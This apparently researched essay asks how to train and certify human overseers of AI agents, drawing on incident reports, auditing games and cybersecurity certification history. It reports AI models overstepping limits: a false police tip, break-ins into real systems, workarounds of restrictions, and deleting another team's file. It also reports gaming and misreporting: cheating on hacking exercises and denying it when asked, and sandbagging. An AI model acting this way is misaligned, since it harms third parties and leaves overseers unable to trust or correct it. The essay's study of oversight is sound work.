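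Relying on agents may also erode this knowledge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who delegate their work get less practice in the skills they need to check it. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one AI user described their own coding skills as "getting rusty". If this is common, a programmer could be worse at finding silent defects after five years of supervising agents than at the start, and a certificate from the first year would not show the decline. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from older kinds of automation or from self-reports. Researchers could test the argument by giving the same overseers planted faults every few months and comparing those who still do some of the work by hand with those who don't.

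## Learning from real incidents and from planted faults

An employer who tests overseers every few months needs a steady supply of faults with known answers. Real incidents are one source, but people can learn only from the incidents they find out about. Several incidents in 2026 went unnoticed for weeks or months, even inside the company that ran the tests.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the Philadelphia police tips about unsolved killings. Although it had no information, the model filled in the form for a real case and wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

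The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). They criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

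Anthropic found this and similar problems during a review that began in July, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). Fortune does not report when anyone at Anthropic first noticed the tip. If someone noticed it in July, the company was slow to tell the police. If no one noticed it until late September, the company did not know for two months what its own test had done, and nobody could have learned from the failure in that time.

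*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published two days after telling the police, describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a fee or access token to reach data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a web tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. An overseer who checked only whether the agent had finished its task could easily have counted such a case as a success, because the workaround allowed the agent to finish.

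### What changed, and who could learn from it

Anthropic began its July review because OpenAI had just disclosed, according to PBS, that its models had hacked another company during testing. Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

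The search missed some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found them in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed runs included a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

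People could not have done that review themselves. At ten minutes each, 9.2 million transcripts would take about 1.5 million hours to read, or 850 years of full-time work for one person. So even at a company with hundreds of millions of records, human overseers see only the few failures that software selects, which gives them practice in judging failures but little in finding them.

The incidents led to changes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, Сизов reports. It also built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and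 alerts a human.

These changes protect people who run tests whether or not they know about the incidents. In that sense, the organisations learned more than any individual overseer did. But receiving an alert doesn't teach an evaluator to recognise the problem unaided, which could matter if they move to an employer without such a classifier.

Outsiders depend on what the company publishes. In its October report, Anthropic did not name the organisations involved and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but outside evaluators therefore learn what kinds of failure to expect and little about how to spot them.

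The September report is more useful for training because Anthropic released a full transcript of one incident. The researchers also edited that transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions. A trainer could change the evidence in the same way, ask learners to predict what the model will do, and then show them. Elsewhere, Anthropic argues that concrete cases, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change, allow developers and evaluators to measure similar failures. To do that, they need published accounts with enough detail to recognise a similar failure.

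### How often one overseer sees a serious failure

The number of lessons that an overseer gets from real failures in a year is roughly:

lessons per year = runs reviewed × failure rate × chance that someone notices the failure and traces its cause

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose an overseer reviews 5,000 runs a year, one run in 100,000 contains a serious failure, and the overseer notices and traces half of these:

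5,000 × (1 / 100,000) × 0.5 = 0.025

That is one lesson every 40 years. If failures occur at random, an overseer has about a 22% chance of getting at least one lesson in ten years, so requiring ten years' experience would mostly select people who had never knowingly seen a serious failure.

The assumed failure rate is not far from the only real figure available. Three break-ins in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, which would give an overseer one lesson every 19 years. Assuming overseers notice half the failures may be generous, since Anthropic apparently knew about none of the four break-ins before it looked for them.

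The rate also depends heavily on the setting. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An evaluator who runs tests like this could see more serious failures in a week than a deployer sees in a career. An employer therefore learns little from "three years' experience with AI agents" without asking what the agents were doing.

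If the employer instead plants faults in 2% of the 5,000 runs, the overseer gets 100 scored cases a year, 4,000 times as many as from real incidents. Real incidents would teach as much overall only if each one taught as much as 4,000 planted faults. A real incident may well teach more than a single planted fault, because people remember it and see its consequences, but the coding experiment described earlier gives some reason to doubt that the effect of one visible failure lasts.

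Reviewing 100 planted cases a year takes about 17 hours at ten minutes each. Judging by the airport data, an employer might need two years of scores before relying on them for decisions about one person. Airports can plant threats safely because each threat is only an image. A deployer would have to ensure that a planted invoice could never trigger a real payment, and the simplest way is to plant faults in copies of past work.

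Sharing real incidents would also help. In the same example, 1,000 overseers would together notice and trace 25 serious failures a year. If their employers published all 25 in detail, each overseer could study 25 cases a year instead of one every 40 years. Reading about a failure is not the same as having to find it, but most overseers have no better way to learn from rare, real failures.

### Common failures

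Less serious failures can be much more common. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Someone who checked only the free space would not have noticed the problem.

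The table applies the tracker's rates to the overseer who reviews 5,000 runs a year. The last two columns are illustrative and again assume the overseer notices half of the failures.

| Model | Runs with cheating in Gray Swan's test | Cheating in 5,000 runs | Cases noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 40 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 400 | 200 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 930 | 465 |
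| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 3,140 | 1,570 |

At these rates, overseers would see plenty of cheating without anyone planting it, but the rates come from Gray Swan's test scenarios and may be very different in ordinary use. If agents cheated a hundredth as often in real work, an overseer of GPT-6.2 Astra would notice one case every five years, while an overseer of Gemini 3.8 Flash would still notice about 16 a year.

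A company that chooses the most reliable model will give its overseers the least experience with model failures. That is still the right choice, but such companies need planted faults the most. Someone who learned to supervise a model that often cheats may have more relevant experience than someone who has spent longer with a reliable one.

How much overseers learn from common failures also depends on how closely they look. In July 2026, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reported on 22 models that each attempted 23 hacking exercises. With the standard instructions, models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test system's files. An evaluator who looked only at the pass rate would have overestimated what the models could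 do, in some cases by a factor of five.

Earlier audits had found much less cheating. NIST reported it in 0.3% of the logs from a hacking benchmark called Cybench, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Some of the gap may come from differences between the models, and NIST's figure covers all logs, not just those from successful runs. Closer reading probably also explains part of the gap, because Kouremetis's team audited each of its 1,518 runs individually.

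Overseers can't reliably find out whether an agent cheated by asking it. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

### Exercises built from past cases

Gary Klein, who studied how fire commanders decide, has helped develop a way to pass on experience without the original incident. The method, called ShadowBox, came from an idea by Neil Hintze, a New York fire officer. It works as follows:

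1. The trainee reads a scenario based on a difficult case, which stops at several decision points.
2. At each point, the trainee ranks a few options, such as what to do next or which piece of information matters most, and writes down their reasons.
3. They then see how a small panel of experts ranked the same options, and why.
4. They compare the two and note what the experts noticed that they had missed.

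The experts have to do this only once, so a course can use their answers with any number of trainees. That would be a major advantage in AI oversight, which has few experts.

A course writer could start with the transcript that Anthropic released in September. The trainee might read up to the first sign that the model's target could be real, then rank four options: end the run, check the network settings, ask the partner who built the test, or let the model continue while watching it. The reasons matter more than the ranking itself. For example, an experienced evaluator might point to a web address that nobody would have put in a simulation, and the trainee would know to look for one next time.

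In *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, Klein and Borders (2016) tested the method on American service members who were learning to deal with civilians. After less than a day of training, their rankings were closer to the experts' than those of untrained people. This is encouraging for such a short course, but the study measured agreement with experts, not success in the field, and if the experts are wrong, trainees will learn their mistakes.

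That risk is greater for AI than for firefighting, because experienced fire commanders have seen the results of many of their decisions. A panel of AI evaluators may have seen very few serious failures, given the arithmetic above. Course writers could reduce the risk by using cases where a later investigation settled what had happened, and by scoring trainees against its findings as well as the panel's judgments.

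### Public red-teaming competitions

Red-teamers can practice without waiting for an incident or a job. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to make AI models break their rules. It has held 19 since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. The company doesn't tell competitors which model they are attacking, so they can't rely on what they know about a particular model.

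The tracker reports that, across one set of 26 models, 4,508 red-teamers sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's rules 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever succeeded, averaging 133 successes each.

As in ordinary red-teaming, useful feedback comes mainly from successful attacks, so the three quarters of entrants who never succeeded may have learned little. Some of them probably sent a few messages and left. We can't tell from the figures whether the entrants who succeeded had improved with practice or were already skilled when they arrived.

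Beginners might do better to start with weaker models. In the November 2026 competition, attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts (about one in 330) on the hardest model to break and 11.4% (about one in nine) on the easiest. A course could introduce harder models as the student improves, the way X-Ray Tutor does with hidden threats.

A competition record could also serve as a credential. It shows what someone has achieved against real models, and candidates can earn one without paying or taking a course. An employer hiring a red-teamer might reasonably prefer it to a pass in a multiple-choice exam. It is weaker evidence of other skills the job requires, such as judging how serious a weakness is, checking whether a fix works or deciding when to stop looking.

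### Auditing games

Auditing games give evaluators similar practice. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is. Because the first group knows the flaw, it can score the second group's findings.

In the best-known game, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret aim (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). During training, a program called a reward model scores an AI's answers. The researchers made up some odd preferences, taught their model that reward models have them, and trained it to satisfy those preferences whether or not this helped the user. One supposed preference was for chocolate in recipes, so the model added it even where it didn't belong.

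Four teams of researchers had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had access to its internal parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Their methods included searching the training data, testing the model's behaviour in conversation, and using tools that identify concepts inside the network. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the aim.

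Access seems to have mattered a great deal, although with only four teams it is hard to separate its effect from that of skill. Many outside auditors have access closer to the fourth team's. If capable researchers with that access can't succeed in three days, certification won't make up for the limited access. The game also doesn't show what training achieves, because everyone who took part already worked in AI research.

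AI agents can now play these games too. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues (2025) had an agent investigate the same model. The agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers combined findings from many parallel investigations. Agents could therefore do some of an evaluator's searching, which would make it more important for the evaluator to judge whether an agent's findings are right.

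The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately hides what it can do. Sandbagging is one more possible explanation for a poor evaluation result. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues describe how one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and the other team could not reliably tell which ones.

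One method, training the sandbagging models briefly on a single correct demonstration of the task, did get them to perform fully. But it sometimes also improved models that were simply weak, so an evaluator who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would raise false alarms. The investigators were specialists and still failed, so a course that promised to teach people to detect sandbagging would probably promise more than its teachers could do.

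Most auditing games use one model or a handful, too few for repeated practice. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built a larger set, *AuditBench*, with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. They built it to test auditing tools, and found that some tools produced good evidence on their own but did not help an AI agent that used them. Such tools may also fail to help people, just as the interface that let users check an agent's log faster did not help them catch more errors.

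An evaluator could practise on some of these models and take an exam on the others, but the exam would be slow. If each investigation took three days, an exam with 20 models would take 60 working days, and the score would still depend a good deal on luck. Games are therefore more practical for training than for certification, unless examiners can find hidden flaws that a competent evaluator can uncover in an hour or two.

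No published game seems to have included a test of whether people who play several games get better at finding a new kind of flaw. Until somebody runs that test, the case for using games in training rests on their similarity to other kinds of practice that have worked.

### Faults that nobody thought to plant

The main objection is that people who practice on planted faults learn to find the faults designers imagined. Few designers in early 2026 would have thought of an agent sending the police a false murder tip during a web-browsing test. Airport screeners did much worse with unfamiliar items than with those they had trained on.

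A designer's idea of how models misbehave can quickly go out of date. In the hacking exercises, Kouremetis's team told models not to cheat and warned them of the consequences. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system. An overseer who had practised on faults from the first set of runs would have learned to look for web searches, and changing a few sentences in the instructions would have made much of that practice less useful.

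Experience has the same weakness, because people who learn from incidents learn to find the kinds of fault that have already happened and been noticed. A deployer who has never discovered a silent defect is no better prepared for an unfamiliar one than a colleague who has practised on 100 planted ones. This weakness is therefore more a reason to choose planted faults carefully than to wait for real ones.

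Designers can also rely less on imagination. The Navy's examiners took their faults from problems that ships had reported, and AI course writers could do something similar with published incidents and near misses. Anthropic's monitors found that models had exploited several errors in the setup of its test environments without compromising outside systems. Such near misses are more common than serious incidents and less embarrassing to publish. Kouremetis's baseline runs alone should contain nearly 80 passes that involved cheating nobody had planted.

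Auditing games are a more interesting reply, because the designers plant a cause and the model produces the symptoms. Marks and colleagues trained their model to satisfy only some of the made-up preferences, and it also satisfied others they had never trained it to act on. The teams therefore studied behaviour that nobody had scripted in detail. This is closer to a real failure than a wrong number in an invoice, although the researchers still chose the hidden aim.

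An employer or certification body could measure how serious the objection is. It would train overseers on faults planted by one group of designers, then test them on faults planted by a second group that had never seen the course, and on real failures from models released after the training. Suppose graduates found 80% of the first group's faults and 50% of the second group's. The employer should expect their performance at work to be closer to 50%, and perhaps lower, because the second group's faults would also be invented.

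## Whether AI oversight is stable enough to certify

A certification body would have to repeat a test like this whenever the leading models changed, because graduates who found half the unfamiliar faults one year might find far fewer the next. Cybersecurity has had a milder form of this problem for decades. Two panels of American experts, one in 2010 and one in 2013, examined the value of certificates in that field. Because both relied mainly on expert opinion rather than measurements of performance, their reasoning is more useful than their conclusions.

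### A false sense of security

The 2010 panel, run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concluded in *A Human Capital Crisis in Cybersecurity* that the certificates of the day created "a dangerously false sense of security". People and employers were spending scarce money on credentials that had not been shown to make them better at handling security risks. The exams also tested whether candidates could document compliance with rules, but employers needed people who could find, prevent and respond to attacks.

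*Hackers Wanted*, a RAND study of the cybersecurity labour market, retells one of the panel's examples. The US Departments of State and Commerce both complied with federal security standards, and both used software with flaws that its makers did not yet know about. The State Department had also built a team that could analyse network traffic in detail and write its own security programs. According to the department's witness, this team found an attack moments after it happened. An outsider could not have learned that the State Department could do this from its compliance alone. But this is a single story, and it reflects well on the department that told it.

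Alan Paller of SANS, an organisation that sells security training, offered a kinder explanation in Dark Reading. He thought the certificates had suited the job 25 years earlier, when security relied mostly on soft skills. Governments and criminal gangs then began attacking networks, the work became very technical, and the exams did not keep up. If he was right, a well-designed AI exam could also become outdated without anyone making a mistake.

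The panel still wanted certification. It proposed more rigorous courses, exams with a demanding supervised practical part, higher technical standards in government hiring and purchasing, and a career path like those in medicine and civil engineering. In *Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency and your right to cyber*, the security researcher Michal Zalewski (2010) found it bizarre that the panel criticised certificates and then used that criticism to argue for a federal certification scheme. The two positions are compatible if practical exams identify people who reduce risk, but researchers have hardly tested this.

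Nine years later, employers were still short of highly technical staff and still had no common way to tell which certifications were effective, according to CSIS's *The Cybersecurity Workforce Gap*.

### When an occupation is ready

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, convened the 2013 panel. In the National Academies' *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity*, the panel recommended measures such as certification only when an occupation meets three conditions:

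- Its characteristics are well defined and stable. Ideally it has a common body of knowledge, clear boundaries with other jobs, a career ladder and agreed ethical standards.
- There is credible evidence of a deficiency among its workers, and a compelling argument that the proposed measure would remedy it.
- The benefits outweigh the costs.

The panel did not require the knowledge to be fixed, since even a fast-changing occupation can have a stable core. It described the drawbacks as three trade-offs.

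Certification can keep people out of the field. It may attract some newcomers by making the career more visible, but fees and courses deter others, and people who already do the work may leave if they are required to get a certificate. Suppose 1,000 evaluators each review 100 faulty records a year and find 60 of the faults. If a compulsory exam raises this to 66 each but 200 evaluators leave, the total found each year falls from 60,000 to 52,800.

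Employers can also trust certificates too much. A certificate tells them something about a candidate, but employers who rely on it too heavily may reject the best people, since some of the most skilled people in cybersecurity taught themselves. Employers are partly at fault for misreading certificates. According to *Next In Cybersecurity Certifications* (Hoover, 2010), the head of ISC2 said that people take its CISSP certification as proof of expertise in everything, although ISC2 does not market it that way.

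The remaining drawback is that the knowledge may be out of date before experts have agreed on a standard. The panel also worried that people would learn what the last exam covered and then stop learning. They could end up like the expert bridge players whose habits got in the way when the rules changed.

The panel found a compelling and widely accepted case for certification in only one specialism, digital forensics for use in court. Law and procedure define this work narrowly, so examiners can agree on what to test. Periodic recertification can cover new techniques as they become accepted.

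Even in forensics, two federal organisations disagreed about certification, according to the National Academies' *Approaches to Professionalization*. One wanted all its forensic experts certified so that courts would find them credible. The other discouraged certification because a capable expert might fail an exam, and a lawyer could then use the failure against them. Both were concerned with how experts would appear in court rather than with who recovers evidence better.

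### Applying the criteria to overseers

The table applies the stability condition to the three jobs.

| Role | Knowledge that lasts | Knowledge that dates | Boundaries of the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teamer | Security principles, tracing what an attacker could reach, clear reporting | Wordings that break a particular model, current attack tools | Fairly clear, because penetration testing is an established job |
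| Evaluator | Experimental design, statistics, careful reading of records | Which tests still challenge models, how to contain them | Blurred with AI research and data science |
| Agent deployer | The work itself, separation of duties, sampling, approval limits | Product settings, the usual mistakes of a particular agent | Weak, because most deployers have another occupation |

Red-teamers come closest to meeting it. Prompt injection is a recent attack, but a tester who already knows that a program should not trust outside input will quickly see why it works. The defences are also familiar. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a model could attack weakly defended networks unaided. It advised organisations to install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep full logs (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*), and much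 the same advice would have been sensible ten years earlier.

Courses can teach such foundations quickly to people with high aptitude. CSIS describes a ten-week British programme, the Cyber Retraining Academy, for people like this who had no formal background in security. It began with about 75% theory, including how computers and networks work, and ended with only practical exercises. Every graduate of its first two classes found a job in the industry, including former bartenders and journalists. Their hiring shows that employers wanted them, but not how well they did the work.

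Evaluators have the most durable knowledge. If a model completes 4 of 50 break-in tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 3% to 19%, and the same calculation will apply to next year's models. New tools often use old statistics too. AISI has released one that keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough. Methods for containing the model during a test change faster. AISI announced changes to its own test security in October 2026, so a course written that summer would already have needed revising.

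Some kinds of evaluation may also have too few practitioners to support a certification programme. A forensic science commission notes, in a US Department of Justice document, that creating a programme for fewer than 50 practitioners is difficult. There could easily be fewer than 50 specialists in detecting sandbagging.

Deployers fit the criteria worst. An accountant who supervises an invoice agent is still mainly an accountant. The lasting part of the job is knowing how the books should look and never letting one party both create and approve a payment. The rest can change with a software update. For example, a deployer who had learned to approve each of Claude Code's requests would have found later in 2026 that Anthropic had changed the default. Adding a short, frequently revised module to accounting qualifications would make more sense than creating a profession of agent deployers.

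The idea of a new AI oversight credential is awkward because the knowledge it would add, which is specific to AI, goes out of date fastest. Universities and professional bodies already teach and examine much of the knowledge that lasts, such as statistics, security and accounting.

The deficiency condition is only half met. The deficiency is real, since experiments show that people miss many of an agent's silent defects and approve most dangerous commands. But the panel also asked for a compelling argument that the proposed remedy would work, and the evidence of improvement so far is for practice and feedback, not certificates.

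The AI oversight work most like digital forensics would be work whose methods a law or regulator specifies in detail. Auditing an AI system against a written legal requirement might fit once the standards exist. Reconstructing an agent's actions from its logs for use in court might also fit, since the expert would have to show qualifications there anyway.

### How fast the subject moves

ISC2 revised the CISSP syllabus in 2018, 2021 and 2024, about every three years. Between April and November 2026, OpenAI alone released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly one model every two months. At that rate, OpenAI would release about 18 models between CISSP revisions.

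Counting releases may exaggerate the problem, because a new model can fail in the same ways as earlier ones. AISI's cyber ranges, simulated company networks that models try to break into, better show how much changed. The table uses the institute's April report, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

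| | Reported in April 2026 | Reported in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, following many good defensive practices |
| Deliberately planted way in | Yes | No |
| Best model tested | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Runs solved | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved the harder range in 15.4 hours, for $168. GPT-6 Astra also solved it in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The results show a large change in eight months, but they do not show what a member of the public could do to a well-guarded company, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the range had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

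It is also hard to write a test that lasts. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy range with help from a security firm, and models solved it the first time it was used. AISI's chief executive said he had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. A certification body could likewise spend five months on a practical exam and find that models solve it on first use.

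Other measurements agree. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in one set of tests, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although neither solved any in the top category (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). AISI also estimates how long a cyber task, measured by the time a human expert would need, models can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The length of task after *t* months is then:

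length after *t* months = length now × 2<sup>t / 4.7</sup>

If the trend continued, models would handle tasks about six times as long by the end of a one-year certificate, and about 200 times as long by the end of a three-year syllabus. Three months earlier, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would make tasks about 3 times as long after one year and 23 times as long after three. A syllabus committee that relied on that estimate in November 2025 would have planned for far too little change.

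These figures measure what models can do, not what overseers need to know. But if an agent that used to work alone for an hour now works for six, its deployer has six times as much to review and more chances to miss an early mistake that affects everything after it.

### When a candidate's AI can pass the exam

The same progress threatens the exams themselves. Language models already do well on practice questions for IT certifications, and a candidate in South Korea used AI to cheat in a real professional exam. He answered 159 of 160 questions correctly in the first stage of the tax accountant exam in April 2026, later finished first overall, and admitted cheating in November (Jung, 2026, *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI*). He had photographed the questions with a miniature camera, sent them to an AI and read the answers on a smartphone.

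The candidate's own knowledge may have contributed to his score. His marks in the written second stage, given in IANS's *Top scorer in tax accountant exam turns himself in over AI-assisted cheating* (2026), came to about 95% in accounting and 70% in tax law, assuming the four papers carried equal weight. He said he had also used the same method in a certified public accountant exam.

He confessed after people online became suspicious, and they did so only after he revealed his marks in a media interview. This is more worrying than his score, because a candidate who aimed for a bare pass and kept quiet would probably have gone unnoticed. The known cases therefore don't show how common it is for candidates to do what he did.

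Exam authorities have mostly responded with searches. South Korea decided to inspect every test taker's glasses in every session of its college entrance exam (Han, *From metal detectors to eyeglass checks, US exams confront AI cheating*, 2026). Its education minister resigned after a backlash against the anti-AI measures (Jeyaretnam, *South Korean Education Minister Resigns After Backlash Toward Anti-AI Measures*, 2026). In England, exam boards must train invigilators to deal with wearable technology before next summer's school exams (Tes, *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech*, 2026).

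Many professional exams already had stricter rules. Han says Prometric, which runs licensing exams for American doctors and accountants, screens candidates with metal detectors, checks their pockets and glasses, and repeats these checks after every break. There are few public reports of people using smart glasses in major American exams, but it isn't clear whether the checks prevent cheating or miss it.

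Searching candidates can prevent cheating on a knowledge exam, but it doesn't make the exam more relevant. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a university provost argues that exams without technology are a poor way to test students' skills. The argument is stronger for overseers, who will nearly always have AI tools at work.

A practical exam that allows AI, like OffSec's, avoids this problem, but a strong enough model can pass it with little help from the candidate. Suppose the pass mark is 75 points out of 100 and a model working alone scores 70. A candidate who scores 78 with its help passes but has added only 8 points. If a new model scores 90 alone, everyone who can use it passes, and the certificate no longer distinguishes between them. AISI warned in April that networks without defences would soon stop distinguishing between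 the strongest models. Exams that use such networks will then also stop distinguishing between the people who use those models.

Issuers could deal with this by publishing the scores leading models get on their own and updating the exam when a model comes close to passing. At Zero Energy's median price, 12 runs would cost around $2,000, not much more than OffSec charges one candidate for its course. Issuers would have to test the models available to candidates, with safeguards on, because a public model may refuse to attack anything.

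An exam could also test oversight directly. Candidates would receive an agent's finished work, some of it with hidden defects, and could use any AI to check it. If a model found every defect alone, employers would learn to use the model for that job. If it missed some, candidates who knew where the model was weak would score higher. A short section without AI would still be useful, because an overseer's assistant may be built on the same model as the agent and make the same mistakes.

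### What certification offers besides skill

Supporters of certification can accept much of this. Their simplest reply is that an exam can change and holders can renew often, as the 2013 panel recommended. Anthropic's and Microsoft's credentials last only a year. But the average holder who renews once a year took the last assessment six months ago, about three OpenAI models ago. Renewing more often is cheap only if the assessment is online and lightly supervised, which is where AI makes cheating easiest. The CISSP exam, taken under supervision at a test centre, costs $749 (ANSI's *ISC2 Certified Information Systems Security Professional*). Sitting an exam at that price every two months would cost nearly $4,500 a year.

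Wallace Dalrymple of the exam company PSI argues in *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure* (2026) that several layers of security can keep remote exams trustworthy. PSI has a commercial interest in this claim, but if it is true, frequent renewal becomes much more practical.

Another reply is to certify narrow jobs, whose knowledge is easier to define and update. The 2013 panel suggested dividing a field into sufficiently narrow specialties, but thought that certifying every separate role would go too far. A certificate in testing customer-service agents for prompt injection might suit both employers and examiners, but one in testing a single company's agent would tie the holder to a product that could be discontinued.

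The best defence of certification is that a certification body can require its members to follow a code of ethics and expel those who break it. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator to test a model, then asks them to leave an embarrassing result out of the report. An evaluator who could lose their certificate has an extra reason to refuse, and can cite the code instead of arguing alone with the client. This could be valuable even if certified evaluators found no more faults than uncertified ones.

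Matt Palmer, commenting on Schneier's *Is Cybersecurity a Profession?* (2013), objected to the National Academies report it discussed. He complained that security workers had no shared view of acceptable conduct and that some managers saw them as one more risk to manage. Another commenter wrote that a colleague with no security background took a one-week class, came back "certified" and was promoted above her, though she had an advanced degree. Both commenters could be right, since a profession may need common standards and still reward the wrong people.

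Demand may also bring certification whether or not it works. Dan Geer, who sat on the CSIS panel, disliked certification but thought it was coming. He argued that a shortage of experts attracts charlatans, and that the prospect of legal liability makes employers want protection from them (Geer, 2010). Zalewski doubted that charlatans had become more common. Nobody seems to have counted them in AI oversight, but the conditions Geer described are present, since audits have deadlines and few people have done the work before.

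A certificate can make overseers accountable only for what they can reasonably promise. The National Academies panel pointed out that a licensed civil engineer can say with some certainty that a bridge will stand under stated conditions. It thought licensing cybersecurity workers was probably premature, partly because nobody could say the equivalent about software. AI evaluators can promise even less. A professional body could fairly discipline an evaluator for not reading the records or for hiding a bad result, but not for failing to guarantee that a model was safe.
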